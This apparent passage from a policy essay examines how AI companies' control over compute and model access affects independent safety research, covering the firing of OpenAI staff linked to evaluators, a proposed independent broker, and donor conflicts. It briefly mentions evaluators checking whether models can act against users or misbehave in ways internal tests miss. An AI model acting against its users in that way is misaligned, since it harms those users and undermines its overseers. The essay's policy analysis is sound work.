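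Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had permission to use the account for recruiting, and when she no longer needed access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. According to the letter, she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

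Outsiders can't judge between these accounts, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Only Korbak reports that OpenAI gave contact with METR as the reason, so the case does not establish that the company punishes people for helping evaluators. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end METR's work or reduce auditors' access. OpenAI did not end METR's work, and six weeks later it announced a new agreement for METR to examine its largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed.

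OpenAI has given outside researchers less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September, though nothing public links this to the firings. He pledged "employee level" access, but the pilot is much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. In December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot with Apollo as well. This might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo wrote in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it had insisted on the right to explain such limits publicly.

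Complaints about access also predate the firings. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had given METR and Redwood Research, both nonprofits working on the Hugging Face case, data for only a limited period, and whether it had refused them anything.

The dismissals show that an evaluator may depend heavily on one employee at the company. METR lost its technical contact weeks after publishing its report. A contract with OpenAI could not have saved his job, but it could have named a deputy, listed what both people could share and given METR another route for its questions. The letter asks OpenAI for similar rules, so that staff know how they may work with outside groups.

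### Would a broker help?

A broker could partly separate researchers from the company that supplies their computing. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution in the United States, has played a similar role since 1980. The Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry share its core costs, but neither chooses the studies, and the institute publishes the results whichever side they favor. In 2000, it reported a reanalysis of two large studies linking fine particles in the air to early death. Industry had attacked those studies, but the reanalysis largely upheld them.

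Carmakers had a strong reason to pay for this because they needed evidence their regulator would believe. AI companies do not yet face a regulator that powerful, so a broker would have to offer them something else, such as taking over the vetting and support they would otherwise provide themselves.

Pooling computing from several providers protects researchers who need chips. If five providers each supply a fifth of the hours, losing one leaves 80 percent, and most jobs can move to another provider's machines. Pooling does much less to protect model access, since only OpenAI can restore access to an OpenAI model. It also fails when all the donors dislike the same finding, for example that governments should regulate the whole industry more strictly.

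**Blind selection** would, in rough outline, require the provider to commit to an amount of computing and a broad field before applications open. The broker's reviewers would choose the projects, and only the provider's compliance staff would learn the researchers' names before publication. This is easier to arrange for chips than for models.

A company lending a private model will want to know who is using it, and OpenAI's right to approve Transluce's staff is probably the normal arrangement. The broker could accept vetoes on stated security grounds and keep count of them. Suppose it nominates 20 researchers over two years and records beforehand that eight have criticised the company in public. The company rejects six people, five of them critics. If criticism made no difference, the chance of rejecting five or more critics would be:

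(C(8,5) × C(12,1) + C(8,6)) ÷ C(20,6) = 700 ÷ 38,760 ≈ 1.8%

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The broker could show a pattern like this, which a single rejected researcher could never do, and the company would know that the broker was keeping count.

Multi-year commitments delay any punishment. A provider that promises three years of computing can't withdraw it over a paper it dislikes in the first year, but by the third year the researchers are thinking about renewal. A rolling commitment avoids this because the provider would add another year each January, so a decision to leave would always take two years to have its full effect. Owners of surplus chips will rarely agree to this, since they may not offer a charity even 90 days' notice. The broker could ask for rolling terms on the reserved minimum only.

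**Guaranteed publication** is the easiest of these measures to adopt, and a broker should make it a condition of accepting any donation. The provider would get a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to point out trade secrets, personal data or details that would help an attacker. If it raised no objection, the researcher could publish. Someone other than the provider would settle disputes, and the paper would state what kind of material had been removed. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before publication, which is reasonable for a security flaw if the delay has an end date. The broker should post a short description of each study at the start, so that readers notice if the results never appear.

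### Who watches the broker?

A broker depends on donors even more than a researcher does, because it needs their computing for every project. It might reject a proposal that would embarrass its largest donor, and to the applicant this would look like an ordinary rejection.

The tobacco industry ran the Council for Tobacco Research, which looked independent. A board of scientific advisers awarded grants, but industry lawyers also directed money to "special projects" that could help the companies in court. A broker that lets computing providers nominate projects outside the normal review would repeat that arrangement.

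Several rules would make favouritism harder. No provider should sit on the board or supply more than, say, 30 percent of the computing, and staff who negotiate with a company should wait a year before working for it. An outside panel could also review a random sample of proposals each year without knowing which ones the broker had funded. If the panel rated rejected proposals that were critical of donors as highly as the funded ones, the broker would have to explain the rejections. The panel needs its own money, since the broker could otherwise stop paying for unwelcome audits.

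None of this prevents unintentional bias. Reviewers who came from AI companies, or hope to work there, may share the companies' view of which risks are serious. A second broker with different reviewers would help more than another rule, because researchers turned down by one broker could apply to the other.

### Donors who own AI shares

Charitable money is one alternative to company support, and it already pays for much of the outside scrutiny of AI companies. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. But Dustin Moskovitz, one of the foundation's main donors, was an early investor in Anthropic, and new donors will have closer ties. In September 2026, Alexander Berger, the foundation's chief executive, projected that wealth from AI would add roughly $40 billion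 a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Stan concludes that money for independent scrutiny will increasingly rise and fall with the value of the companies being scrutinized.

Newly listed shares can lose value quickly. Facebook's shares fell below their $38 offer price within days of listing in May 2012 and had lost more than half their value by early September. A foundation that had planned its grants around the offer price would have had to cut them.

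A foundation that holds a company's shares can lose more from a safety finding than it gives in a grant. If it holds $1 billion of shares and a finding lowers the price by 4 percent, it loses $40 million, more than Redwood's whole grant. Few findings will move a share price that much, and a programme officer may never think about the possible loss. Still, the foundation can remove most of the conflict of interest by selling the shares soon after it receives them and paying multi-year grants from the proceeds.

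Even if a foundation keeps its shares in an AI company, its grants leave researchers freer than computing supplied by the company does. The foundation usually has no trade secrets that a paper could reveal and no product team asking to see a draft, and it cannot cut off access to a model. Researchers can spend the grant with any computing provider. But those who need a private model still have to ask its owner for access.

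### Free computing and faster AI

Free computing for researchers contributes very little to AI capabilities in terms of raw computing, though a common objection is that it will speed them up. Nvidia's pledge to British safety researchers, for example, might support roughly 870 H200s, or about 0.005 percent of the world's AI computing.

Ideas are a bigger concern, because a small experiment can have large effects. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train AI from human judgements, partly as safety research. The method later helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. Some of the new work inside OpenAI could also be useful for both safety and products. Goodfire, for example, will help monitor and debug training runs, and the main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's own researchers.

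A broker can partly meet this objection through the projects it chooses. Testing a model for hidden flaws or measuring how easily its safeguards can be removed usually does little to make the next model more capable, whereas better training methods may do a lot. The broker can rank proposals by this risk and still support a few risky ones whose safety benefit looks large. It will make mistakes, but AI companies already have far more researchers and chips for finding better training methods, so a mistaken award is more likely to make an advance happen slightly sooner than to cause one that would never have happened.

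### A good name at a low price

Critics may also object that companies use donations to gain respectability. Chesterman and Loy define academic authority partly as the ability to validate knowledge independently of commercial power, and note that this authority depends on public trust. A company gains some of that trust when its logo appears beside a university's. Donations can also affect politics. Bertrand and colleagues (2021) found that after a company gave money to a US nonprofit, the nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same proposed federal rules as the company, and its comments became more similar to the company's.

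The reply is that the public gets something in exchange. If a company gives a million GPU-hours and researchers find real flaws, the company has arguably earned some credit. Mowshowitz takes this view of OpenAI's pilots. He welcomes them as voluntary work with credible partners but insists that they fall short of Altman's pledge. A broker can make the credit depend on delivery by publishing the hours each provider promised, the hours researchers received and any access the provider refused. It should also forbid donors from using researchers' names in advertising, a practice Anthropic's science programme allows.

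### Nvidia as donor and seller

Unlike OpenAI, Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in the industry. Nvidia makes some open models, but an unflattering result about GPT or Claude would do it little harm. Its pledge averages about $50 million a year and its annual revenue exceeds $200 billion, so the gift costs it at most one dollar in every 4,000 of revenue.

Nvidia may recover some of its pledge. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026), UK cloud partners will provide the computing on terms that the parties have yet to settle. If Nvidia pays them $50 million a year, they spend half of it on new Nvidia hardware, and Nvidia keeps 70 percent of those sales as gross profit, it recovers $17.5 million a year. The researchers will also write more software for Nvidia's chips, which makes changing supplier harder. Both effects make the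 pledge partly a sales expense, although they don't make the computing less useful.

The risk of bias is greater for research that could reduce chip sales, such as work on export controls, tracking where chips go, or limits on large training runs. Nvidia publicly opposed the AI Diffusion Rule. The planned research covers the safety of AI agents, the security of open models and defences against real-world threats. These subjects are worthwhile, and safer open models would probably raise demand for chips, since anyone who runs one needs hardware. Oxford, University College London and Imperial College are to take part. If they choose the projects themselves, Nvidia will have little influence over individual studies, though it has already influenced the list of subjects. Researchers who want to study limits on chips would do better to find another donor, and they may need very little computing,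 since much of that work is policy analysis.
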